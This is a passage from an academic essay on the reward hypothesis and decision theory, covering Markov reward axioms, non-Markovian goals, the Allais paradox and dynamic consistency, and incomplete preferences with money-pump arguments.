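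The new axiom is temporal γ-indifference. For a lottery A over histories, let t·A be the lottery in which step t comes first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom requires that, for every step t and all lotteries A and B, the agent be indifferent between

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B

and

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B, and the agent must do a chore before one of the two. The axiom implies that it doesn't care which one the chore comes before, even if A is much better than B and the chore would delay it. For other values of γ(t), the odd-looking weights express a comparison of strengths of preference. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

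u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

so putting t first multiplies the difference between two futures by γ(t).

A Markov reward now follows in a few lines. By the four usual axioms the agent has a utility function, and its zero point is arbitrary, so let the empty history ε have utility 0. In the axiom, let A be a single history h and let B be ε. A step followed by nothing is just t, so the indifference gives

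[u(t·h) + γ(t) · u(ε)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t) · u(h)] / (1 + γ(t)).

Multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t), drop the term with u(ε), and write r(t) for u(t), the utility of a history that consists of t alone:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Applying this to a history of three steps gives the discounted sum r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Conversely, if utility has this form, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every lottery A. The difference is therefore the same for A and B, and rearranging that equality gives the axiom. So preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a utility function of this form represents them. The rewards are unique except for their unit.

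One can compute a step's reward and discount factor from an agent's preferences about very short histories. If a step is worth 10 on its own and 19 when it happens twice in a row, its reward is 10 and its discount factor is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this using one-step and two-step histories. Their result also applies when a designer has the preferences and sends rewards to a separate agent. The histories then consist of what the designer observes.

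The paper shows that without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t), the new axiom is essentially equivalent to memorylessness. The theorem's contribution is to cover agents that see only observations and to unify the different ways of adding up rewards under one condition.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when preferences satisfy the five axioms, which is slightly too strong. Suppose an agent adds up ordinary rewards without discounting, then adds 100 to the utility of every history with an odd number of steps. This breaks the fifth axiom, which restricts comparisons between histories of different lengths. But at any given time all policies have produced histories of the same length, so the bonus never affects which policy the agent prefers, and the ordinary rewards still rank the policies correctly.

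The paper assumes that the sets of observations and actions are finite. In a footnote, the authors say only that they "suspect" the results extend to countable sets. The derivation above never uses finiteness, but an environment with infinitely many possible observations can produce lotteries with infinitely many prizes, and the paper's preference relation covers only lotteries with finitely many. Even a countable version would start from a fixed list of steps. If a supplier invents a new kind of repair, r and γ are undefined for it until someone extends the preferences to histories that contain it.

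### Visiting each place exactly once

A traveller has three days and wants to visit each of three towns, P, Q and R, exactly once. A three-day history has utility 1 if she does this and 0 otherwise. She can satisfy the four usual axioms, and her goal is not obviously irrational.

Compare two ways of spending the last two days, Q then R or P then R. If she spent the first day in P, the first plan completes the tour and the second takes her back to P. If she spent it in Q, the second plan is the one that works. The fifth axiom would require both of these:

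u(PQR) − u(PPR) = γ(P) · [u(QR) − u(PR)]

u(QQR) − u(QPR) = γ(Q) · [u(QR) − u(PR)].

The left side is 1 in the first equation and −1 in the second. Discount factors are never negative, so the right sides cannot have opposite signs, and the traveller violates the axiom. Allowing factors above 1 would not change this. The guard's lamp example violates the axiom in the same way, because in the second room blue is the better choice after red in the first, and red is the better choice after blue.

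The standard reply is that the modeller has left something out of the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past when a goal is not Markovian. The guard's state can include the colour of the last lamp, with a reward for changing colour. The traveller's state can include the set of towns she has visited and whether she has repeated any. She then receives a reward of 1 on the last day if every town is in the set, and 0 at every other step. Similarly, the indebted owner's goal could be expressed as a reward once the state included her running total and the date.

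This reply is correct, but the amount of memory needed depends on the goal. The guard needs to remember one colour. With 20 towns and 20 days, the traveller needs to distinguish 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, combinations of a current town and a set of visited towns that includes it. That is still far fewer than the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ or so complete tours the traveller would have to distinguish by remembering the route. With 50 towns, the number of combinations rises to about 2.8 × 10¹⁶. If the traveller wants never to visit the same place twice in a country where people keep founding new towns, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

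Pitis describes a general way to build the larger state. Two histories are equivalent if they end in the same original state and the agent would rank all future policies identically after either one. Each class of equivalent histories becomes a new state. He notes that there may be uncountably many classes even if there are finitely many original states. This can happen only with uncountably many actions, because finitely many states and countably many actions produce only countably many finite histories. But even a countably infinite number of classes is a problem for a method that sweeps through every state.

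In the worst case, no two histories are equivalent and the state is the whole history. The reward is then the one given at the beginning of this section, u(h followed by t) − u(h). Every agent that satisfies the four usual axioms then fits the reward hypothesis, but the hypothesis adds nothing to expected utility. Planning in the enlarged MDP also takes no less computation than planning with the decision tree, since the agent never visits the same state twice. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Someone who defends the hypothesis as a guide to building agents must therefore hold that the goals people care about need only short summaries of the past.

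Haskell (2026) studies how short the summary of the history can be in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. In his model, a person chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods, and past consumption can change the person's tastes and attitude to risk. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any further shared step. He proves that no smaller memory is enough to evaluate the same preferences step by step. He also proves that, under further conditions, a Bellman recursion on the merged states yields an optimal policy.

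Haskell's result does not show that a reward exists, because the recursion may combine present consumption and future utility in some way other than addition. The result also requires the person to compare lives with different pasts, such as the same future after a traumatic history and after an elating one. The smallest memory may still be large, as it is for the 20 towns. His rule merges routes that end in the same town and have covered the same towns in a different order. It cannot merge two routes that have each visited the same number of towns without a repeat but have covered different sets, because visiting the towns missing from one would complete that tour but make the other repeat a town. The goal therefore requires the ten million combinations, however it is modelled.

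### Goals that more memory does not fix

Some objectives conflict with the four usual axioms, and enlarging the state doesn't resolve the conflict. For example, a taxi firm might want the highest expected income while keeping expected energy use within a budget, so that it ranks any plan that meets the budget above any plan that doesn't. Driving slowly earns 5 and uses exactly the budget. Driving fast earns 10 but uses 1 unit more than the budget, and staying parked earns nothing and uses 1 unit less. The firm therefore prefers driving slowly to driving fast. But if each is mixed with an even chance of staying parked, the slow mixture earns 2.5 on average, while the fast mixture earns 5 and its expected energy use exactly meets the budget. The firm now prefers the fast mixture, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

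Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one expected sum while keeping others within limits. Memory doesn't help because the firm's limit applies to an average over possible histories, and a record of the actual history doesn't contain that average. If the firm instead set a fixed penalty for each day over budget, each history would have its own utility, and a record of the energy used so far would be enough.

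Their example about risk is less clear-cut than they suggest. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. To penalize risk, suppose a policy's score is its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The best policy depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward on the original state makes it the only optimal one.

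Bowling and colleagues trace this to the fifth axiom and say that enlarging the state overcomes it. A Markov reward can pick out the best policy if the state includes the first reward. But the objective also violates independence. The agent prefers a sure total of 2 to a sure total of 1, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of 2 or 1 to a sure 1, but its objective does not rank the gamble higher. No utility function on histories can reproduce the agent's full ranking, however much it remembers.

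Other people reject continuity. An owner might refuse to accept any additional chance of a worker's death, however small, for any amount of money. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves what happens to memoryless preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but perhaps not continuity. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent looks at the second number only to break a tie on the first. The multiplier becomes a matrix:

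u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t) · u(h).

For the owner, the first number would measure safety and the second money. Γ(t) can add a multiple of later safety to the money score, but it can't add any later money to the safety score, because then money could take priority over safety at an earlier step. She needs more than one number per step, but she still needs no memory of the past.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence in a language, where the sentence's meaning is the preference ordering the function produces. They rate most of the other languages they list as more expressive than Markov reward, including constrained and risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic, which can express goals such as "reach P, and never return to Q". According to their table, each of these still permits some form of dynamic programming, so a designer who gives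 up Markov reward can sometimes still use Bellman's approach. They also rate long-run average reward as more expressive, whereas Bowling and colleagues count it among the cases their theorem covers. Abel and Ho treat average reward as a separate language from Markov reward, while the 2023 theorem allows a discount factor of 1 and compares running totals. The goals a reward can express depend on both the reward at each step and how the agent adds those rewards up.

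## Dynamic consistency and the case for expected utility

The taxi firm with an energy budget violates independence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't show that this is a fault, because independence is one of its assumptions. Another approach is to try to derive independence from how an agent behaves when it makes its choices one at a time.

The argument uses two properties. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, it is willing to follow the plan it judged best at the outset. Its choices are separable if they depend only on the continuation tree, the part of the decision tree that still lies ahead. A separable agent ignores what might have happened on branches that chance has already ruled out. The drilling company's backward induction relied on both properties.

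### The Allais choices as a tree

Imagine a game show in which a contestant draws one of 100 tickets. Eleven of them let her choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The other 89 tickets pay a fixed prize. On the generous show this prize is $1 million, and on the stingy show it is nothing. Before the draw, each plan for what to do at the choice amounts to a single lottery:

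| Show | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Stingy | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% of nothing |

Many people would plan to take the million on the generous show, where it guarantees they will be rich, and to gamble on the stingy show, where they will probably leave with nothing either way. This is the Allais pattern again, with larger prizes. Once a contestant with these plans has drawn one of the eleven tickets, she faces the same continuation tree on both shows. If her choices are separable, she does the same thing on both, so she breaks one of her plans and is not dynamically consistent.

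An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this conflict, because on each show the 89 tickets add the same amount to the expected utility of both plans. If winning nothing has utility zero, the agent gambles on both shows when 10/11 × u($5 million) is greater than u($1 million), and on neither when it is less.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose the contestant would take the sure million if she reached the choice and considered only what lay ahead. That matches her plan for the generous show but conflicts with her plan for the stingy one. What she does on the stingy show depends on how she deals with that conflict.

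If she is naive, she assumes she will carry out whichever plan looks best now. She intends to gamble, but when she draws one of the eleven tickets, she takes the million instead. Before the draw, this behaviour gave her an 11% chance of $1 million, which is the lottery she rejected.

If she is sophisticated, she predicts this. She knows she would not carry out a plan to gamble, so the best she can expect is the 11% chance of $1 million. She would therefore pay the host a small fee before the draw to commit her to the gamble.

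If she is resolute, she gambles when the time comes because that was the best plan at the outset. She gets the lottery she wanted and pays no fee, but she has to turn down a million dollars at a moment when, based on what lies ahead, she would rather have it.

If she would rather gamble when she reaches the choice, she follows her plan on the stingy show but not on the generous one. There she plans to take a certain million, but then gambles and runs a 1% risk of leaving with nothing.

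### From behaviour in trees to the axioms

The economist Peter Hammond began to develop a general argument from such cases in 1976, and his main statement of it is *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988). *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the argument and sets out its premises. Hammond starts with a rule of behaviour rather than with preferences. The rule specifies one or more acceptable moves at each choice in each decision tree. He then imposes three conditions on it.

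**Unrestricted domain** means that the rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the possible outcomes, including purely hypothetical ones. Hammond argues that a complete theory should handle any problem that might arise. However, he requires each chance branch to have a positive probability. A choice on a branch with probability zero makes no difference to the overall lottery, so any move there would be as good as any other. Hammond explains in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that allowing such branches would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries.

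**Consistency** requires the acceptable moves at a choice to be the same whether we treat the choice as part of a larger tree or as the start of its own tree. Hammond calls this "almost tautological", since an agent that reaches the choice faces only the continuation tree. The condition includes separability, because it makes behaviour depend only on the continuation tree. It does not require the agent to carry out its plans, and Hammond notes that even a naive agent satisfies it.

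**Consequentialism** requires that if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both. The agent may care about any feature of an outcome, but not about the order in which the choices come. The naive contestant violates this condition. Given a single choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, she would take the second. The stingy show makes the same two lotteries available, but there she ends up with the first.

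These conditions yield an ordering of lotteries. The ordering is complete because any two lotteries A and B can form a tree with one choice, where the rule must accept at least one of them. Now suppose the ranking runs in a circle, so that the agent accepts only A from A and B, only B from B and C, and only C from C and A. If all three are on offer at once, it must accept at least one, say A. In another tree, the first move either takes B or leads to a choice between A and C. By consistency, an agent that reaches the second choice takes C, so it can never end up with A. But the same three lotteries are available in both trees, so consequentialism requires A to be acceptable here too, which is a contradiction. Starting with B or C leads to a similar contradiction. The same method proves transitivity when ties are allowed.

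The argument for independence uses a tree in which chance leads to a choice between A and B with probability p, and to C otherwise. The available lotteries are pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. By consistency, the agent chooses between A and B as it would if C had never been possible, so the mixture containing A is acceptable exactly when A is. By consequentialism, the same must hold when the agent chooses directly between the two mixtures, which is the independence axiom. In the game show, p is 0.11 and C is the prize on the other 89 tickets.

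Hammond's 1988 paper also proves the converse, that any ordering that satisfies independence generates behaviour that meets all three conditions. Some of these orderings violate continuity, so the three conditions do not imply it, and there may be no utility function. Consider a chess player who always picks the line of play with the highest chance of winning, and looks at the chance of a draw only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. Continuity would also require some gamble between a win and a loss to be exactly as good as a draw, but no such gamble exists for her, because she prefers even the slightest chance of winning to a certain draw, and a certain draw to a certain loss.

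Hammond rules out such rankings with a further condition. If a move remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some positive limits, it must be acceptable at those limits. Suppose the chess player can choose a bold line that wins with probability ½ + 1/m and otherwise loses, or a cautious one that wins half the time and draws the other half. She picks the bold line however large m is, but rejects it at the limit, where both lines win half the time, which violates the condition. With this condition added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

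### Do risks already borne matter?

Anyone who defends the Allais preferences has to reject one of the three conditions. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects separability. He holds that risks an agent has already borne can still matter to what it should do next. When the contestant on the generous show reaches the choice, she still compares a certain million with the three-way lottery in the table, even though she now knows she didn't draw one of the 89 tickets. On the stingy show, she still compares an 11% chance with a 10% chance. Her preferences at the choice come from her preferences at the outset, so the two never conflict.

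This is most plausible when fairness is at stake. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, Ann and Ben, and would rather toss a coin than give the dose to either of them without a toss. The coin picks Ann. If the doctor looked only at what lay ahead, she would again prefer a toss to giving Ann the dose, and she would keep tossing forever. It seems more sensible to treat Ann, because Ben has already had his chance.

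An orthodox theorist can accept all this and say that the toss changes the outcome. "Ann gets the drug after a fair toss" is different from "Ann gets the drug because the doctor picked her", and a doctor who cares about fairness can value them differently. Hammond recommends including in the outcome anything that matters to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same move for the Allais preferences. If winning nothing is worse when one could have had a guaranteed prize, the description of the outcome should include that disappointment, and the preferences then no longer violate independence.

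Appealing to regret works less well for the game show. A contestant who reaches the choice and gambles has turned down a certain million on either show, so she has the same reason for regret on both. Regret might explain why she treats a single choice between lotteries differently from a choice made during a show, but it can't explain why she should choose differently on the two shows.

Redescription also creates a problem for the orthodox side, because it could excuse any violation of the axioms, leaving a theory that rules nothing out. Hammond concedes that consequentialism becomes a tautology if outcomes can include everything, and says the debate should be about what they ought to include. But rich outcomes are hard to reconcile with his first condition, an unrestricted domain of decision trees. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is an outcome, the domain includes trees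 that end in it even though nobody ever offered a million. It is unclear what an agent should do in an impossible tree, or why its choice there should constrain what it does in possible ones.

If the contestant cares only about money, the orthodox objection to Machina is that his view lets one contestant gamble and another refuse, with the same options and the same chances, because of a prize printed on tickets that neither drew. A contestant who follows his view must also decide how far back to look for risks that count. On the way to the studio she ran a small risk of a fatal accident, and before that thousands of others. If all of these count, she can't make any choice without a record of every risk in her life. If only some count, her choice depends on where she starts the decision tree.

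Savage had made the Allais choices himself and changed his mind when he saw that they violated his axioms. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) quotes Savage's comparison with a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, because the new price of $2,228.41 seems only trivially higher. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake. Hammond rebuilds his argument on the idea that a rational agent avoids consequences it can predict it will regret, where regret means recognising a mistake and not merely having bad luck.

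The comparison supports separability if the man judges more clearly when he considers the radio alone. But he might equally conclude that he has been too stingy about radios. Similarly, the contestant's plan conflicts with her isolated choice, so she has to give up one of them, but Savage's example does not prove that she should give up the plan.

### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. In a chapter titled *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), he finds four separate conditions behind Hammond's principle:

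- the agent judges a plan by the lottery it produces;
- it makes the same choice in a tree as it would among the corresponding plans;
- it is dynamically consistent;
- its choices are separable.

A resolute agent keeps the first three and gives up separability, which has a practical advantage. On the stingy show, the resolute contestant gets the lottery she prefers for free, while the sophisticated contestant either pays a fee to be sure of gambling or settles for a lottery she likes less.

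The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences to follow a plan. If the contestant values keeping her resolutions, then breaking one is part of the outcome, and at the choice she prefers to gamble. If she doesn't value this, she has no reason to gamble when she would rather have the million. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of a different kind of decision tree, in which the later "choices" are not free because the agent has already settled them.

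This objection is strong if preference means what the agent would choose at that moment, all things considered. A resolute contestant could reply that she prefers the million only when she considers the continuation tree on its own, and that her preference all things considered also takes her plan into account. Her position is then close to Machina's, and she too has to explain why a risk that is now over should affect what she does.

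### Weighting risk

Lara Buchak (2013) allows the Allais preferences without saying that outcomes change their value from one lottery to another. In her theory, an agent has a utility function, a probability function and a risk function r, which says how much weight to give to the chance of doing at least as well as some level. If a lottery's possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and u₃, its risk-weighted expected utility is

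u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) · (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that it might not get. Suppose the contestant has this risk function and assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million:

| Situation | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Generous show, before the draw | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
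| Stingy show, before the draw | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| At the choice, looking only ahead | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 |

The agent has the Allais preferences before each draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak's axioms are essentially Savage's, with a strictly weaker condition in place of the sure-thing principle. So these preferences are orderly, and one can describe them exactly.

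The orthodox reply uses the decision tree again. On the generous show, suppose the contestant can either commit herself before the draw or wait to learn whether she has one of the eleven tickets. If she waits, she will gamble whenever she gets the choice. Before the draw, she therefore values waiting at 0.9901 and committing to the million at 1, so she would pay a small amount to avoid free information about her own ticket. By Good's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never does this.

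Buchak defends such payments by distinguishing epistemic from instrumental rationality. Evidence may make the contestant's beliefs more accurate even when receiving it would lead her to act in ways she now considers worse. The encyclopedia notes that people who justify beliefs by their practical value would dispute this distinction. Paying for ignorance is certainly odd, but the contestant who waits does not suffer a sure loss, because ten of the hundred tickets leave her $4 million better off than committing would. She loses only by the standard she applied before the draw. That makes her irrational only if there is a reason to give that standard authority over the one she applies when she chooses, which was also the issue in the dispute with Machina and McClennen.

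Hammond's argument therefore shows that an agent that rejects independence must either let past risks influence its choices or sometimes fail to get a lottery that it could have had by choosing differently later. Someone who finds separability obvious should accept independence, but someone who has Allais preferences on reflection may already doubt separability, and the argument gives them little independent reason to accept it.

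### Discounting and changes of plan

An agent can also abandon its plans when there is no risk. Hammond credits Robert Strotz with the first formal study of this problem, in 1956. Suppose an agent gives a reward k steps away a weight D(k), with D(0) = 1, and measures k from the present each time it chooses. Consider a person with D(k) = 1/(1 + k), a form of hyperbolic discounting, who can have either 100 at step 10 or 110 at step 11. At step 0, these are worth 100/11 ≈ 9.09 and 110/12 ≈ 9.17 to her, so she plans to wait for the 110. At step 10, they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55, so she takes the 100.

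She changes her mind even if nothing unexpected happens. She is indifferent when the smaller reward is nine steps away, and from then on she prefers the smaller reward. If she is naive, she plans to wait and then doesn't. If she is sophisticated, she would give up part of the larger reward to bind herself to waiting. With the rewards ten and eleven steps away, she would accept as little as about 109.1 instead of 110. If she is resolute, she waits without binding herself. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, include hyperbolic discounting in a guide to non-standard preferences that economists can apply to problems such as saving.

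Strotz showed which weights never cause such reversals. The person compares x at delay k with y at delay k + 1 by comparing x · D(k) with y · D(k + 1). For the ranking to stay the same for all amounts x and y as the rewards get closer, the ratio D(k + 1)/D(k) must equal the same number γ at every delay. Since D(0) = 1, D(k) = γᵏ, which is the discounting of an ordinary MDP. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 110 one step from now is worth 104.5, so the person waits. Moving both rewards ten steps further away multiplies both values by about 0.6, so she still waits.

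Tjalling Koopmans reached the same weights in 1960 from a condition called stationarity. Take two streams of consumption that have the same first period. Stationarity requires that their ranking stay the same if we delete that period and move everything else one period earlier. If, in addition, consumption in one period doesn't affect how the person trades off consumption in the others, then under some technical conditions her utility is u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …

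Stationarity is stronger than consistency over time. Someone might give half weight to everything that happens after her seventieth birthday. This violates stationarity, because moving a stream of outcomes earlier can put part of it before the birthday, where it gets full weight. But she never reverses a plan, because the weights are tied to fixed dates. The varying discount factors in the theorems of Pitis and of Bowling and colleagues don't cause reversals for a similar reason. Each factor is tied to a particular step, however far away that step is when the agent makes its plan.

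When consumption is risky, a discounted sum also makes the shape of u determine both how much the person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time, although these seem to be different attitudes. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) consider a consumer who chooses how much to save and how to invest. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for separating the two attitudes while keeping time consistency and indifference to when risks resolve. They also find that quantitatively reasonable departures from their sufficient conditions can produce surprisingly small departures from time consistency.

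### What an MDP builds in

An ordinary MDP has most of these premises built in. The value of an action in a state depends only on the rewards and transitions that follow, so choices are separable. The agent applies the same rewards and the same γ at every step, so by Bellman's principle of optimality it never has a reason to abandon an optimal plan. Averaging over next states gives independence, and using a single real number for value gives completeness and continuity. Two policies that produce the same probability distribution over reward sequences have the same value, as consequentialism requires. The dynamic consistency of optimal policies in MDPs is therefore not evidence for these premises.

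If the state at the choice records only that the contestant has drawn one of the eleven tickets, the Bellman equation gives the same optimal action on both shows. To model a resolute contestant, the modeller has to add the show she is on to the state and let the rewards at the choice depend on it. This reproduces her behaviour, but it again redescribes the outcomes, and it doesn't settle whether she has a good reason to care about the other tickets.

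An MDP describes one environment with fixed action sets, so it does not assume Hammond's unrestricted domain, which requires specifying what the agent would do in every finite tree. A contestant who appears only on the generous show can take the million every time without violating any of Hammond's conditions, because that choice conflicts only with what she would do on the stingy show or in a single choice between lotteries. Even the unrestricted domain contains only trees whose branches are all present from the start, and Hammond later studied trees that gain new branches as the agent moves through them.

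## Complete preferences

Hammond derived completeness from the fact that an agent with two options must accept at least one of them. But an agent can be willing to accept either option without finding them equally good. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) discusses a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. The completeness axiom requires someone facing this choice to judge that at least one career is at least as good as the other, but they may not want to make that judgment about either career.

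### The small-improvement test

Suppose a graduate has job offers from a law firm (A) and an orchestra (B), each with a $1,000 signing bonus, and she prefers neither. The firm then raises its bonus to $2,000, and she prefers this new offer (A⁺) to A. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would now prefer A⁺ to B, because anything better than A is also better than a job exactly as good as A. If she still has no preference between A⁺ and B, she was not indifferent. She cannot rank B against either law offer, and philosophers say that she has a preferential gap, or that the two jobs are incomparable for her.

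Watching her choose between A and B would not reveal whether she has a gap or is indifferent, since she might toss a coin in either case. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that merely replacing all of an agent's indifferences with gaps would make no practical difference. He therefore stipulates that a gap must remain when one of the options is made worse by some small amount. Someone who hasn't yet compared two things doesn't necessarily have a gap between them, because on his view a preference is a disposition to rank two options when one compares them. Completeness then requires only a method of ranking, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Such a method doesn't help, however, with outcomes that nobody has conceived.

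Some philosophers instead say that the graduate's preferences in the clarinet example are indeterminate. On their view, there are several precise ways to fill in her preferences, each of which ranks the two jobs, and nothing determines which way is correct.

### Several utility functions

Robert Aumann (1962) thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He showed that, under some conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that assigns higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. But a lottery's higher expected utility doesn't show that the agent prefers it, because the agent may be unable to compare the two.

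A set of utility functions preserves the distinction. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms have a set U of utility functions such that

A ≼ B exactly when EU_u(A) ≤ EU_u(B) for every u in U.

Their result allows infinitely many prizes, provided that the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. Continuity needs a new form because an agent with gaps in its preferences may find no gamble over a better and a worse option exactly as good as an option ranked between them. The new form requires that if Aₙ ≼ Bₙ for every n in two converging sequences of lotteries, then A ≼ B for their limits A and B.

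Suppose the graduate has two utility functions, one that stresses income and one that stresses music, and a third job is available:

| Job | Income function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law, $1,000 bonus (A) | 10 | 3 |
| Law, $2,000 bonus (A⁺) | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Orchestra, $1,000 bonus (B) | 4 | 9 |
| Teaching music | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A, but they rank law and the orchestra differently. If each further $1,000 adds 0.1 to both scores, the firm would have to add $60,000 to A before she preferred law. The set U is unique only in a qualified sense, since adding the average of the two functions to it would not change her preferences.

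She can also prefer a gamble to a job without preferring either of the gamble's prizes to that job. An even chance of A or B scores 7 and 6 on the two functions, higher than teaching on both, so she prefers the gamble even though she cannot rank A or B alone against teaching.

An ordinary MDP cannot represent an agent whose incomplete preferences are described by several utility functions. It would need a separate reward for each function, and the maximum in the Bellman equation would no longer give a single best value. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also uses several rewards, but it ranks them by priority, so any two policies can be compared.

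### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, a man has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He could also become an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He takes the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary otherwise, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 more to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to return to his original contract.

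A professor who knows all three offers in advance can escape the money pump. He predicts that he would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would return him to the full professorship with less money. He would rather remain an assistant professor, so he stops after the first swap. In Gustafsson's improved pump, the dean therefore asks for the money first, offering to leave the professor alone for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him a free swap to the associate post and, if he refuses that too, a free swap to the assistant post. He would accept the last offer because he prefers the assistant post to his current one. Foreseeing this, he would accept the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant post. Refusing to pay would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor.

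The graduate's preferences contain no cycle, but she can still lose money. Suppose she holds A⁺ and someone offers her B in exchange. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer A⁺ to B. If she then swaps B for A, she has lost $1,000. But her preferences also allow her to refuse either swap. Gustafsson thinks she should refuse the first, because it cannot lead to anything she prefers to A⁺ and could lead to A, which is worse.

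He defends this precaution by arguing that making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because A⁺ is already gone by then and she has no preference between the remaining options. He concludes that the first swap is irrational. This holds even if she would have refused the second, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

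Precaution protects her from two offers but not from four. She again starts with A⁺. Assume that she can't rank any version of the law job against any version of the orchestra job, and that refusing an offer always brings the next one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $1,000 bonus | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law, no bonus | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Orchestra, $1,000 bonus | Offer 4 |
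| 4 | Orchestra, no bonus | Keeps law, $2,000 bonus |

At offer 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her in the orchestra without a bonus, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra with a bonus, so precaution requires her to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between law with no bonus and the orchestra with a bonus, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her in law with no bonus, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to law with $1,000. So she accepts offer 1 and gives up $1,000 that she could have kept by refusing every offer.

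Gustafsson concludes that gaps are irrational. He thinks the argument holds even though nobody is likely to make these four offers, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situation she happens to be in. He also relies on separability by assuming that nothing she has refused affects what she may do at offer 4.

### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent must never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. By offer 4, the graduate has turned down the orchestra with a bonus, so the rule forbids the orchestra without one. Likewise, after refusing law with $1,000, she can't accept law with nothing at offer 2. If she refuses offer 1, she will end up with either law and $2,000 or the orchestra and $1,000, and she has no reason to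 pay to avoid that.

The rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it allows an option C, and she prefers another available option, D. If she had turned down something better than D, it would also have been better than C, and the rule would have forbidden C. So the rule allows D as well. She always has an allowed option, as long as she looks ahead and passes up an offer only when something later is no worse than that offer or any she passed up before. Sami Petersen has since formalized a rule of this kind.

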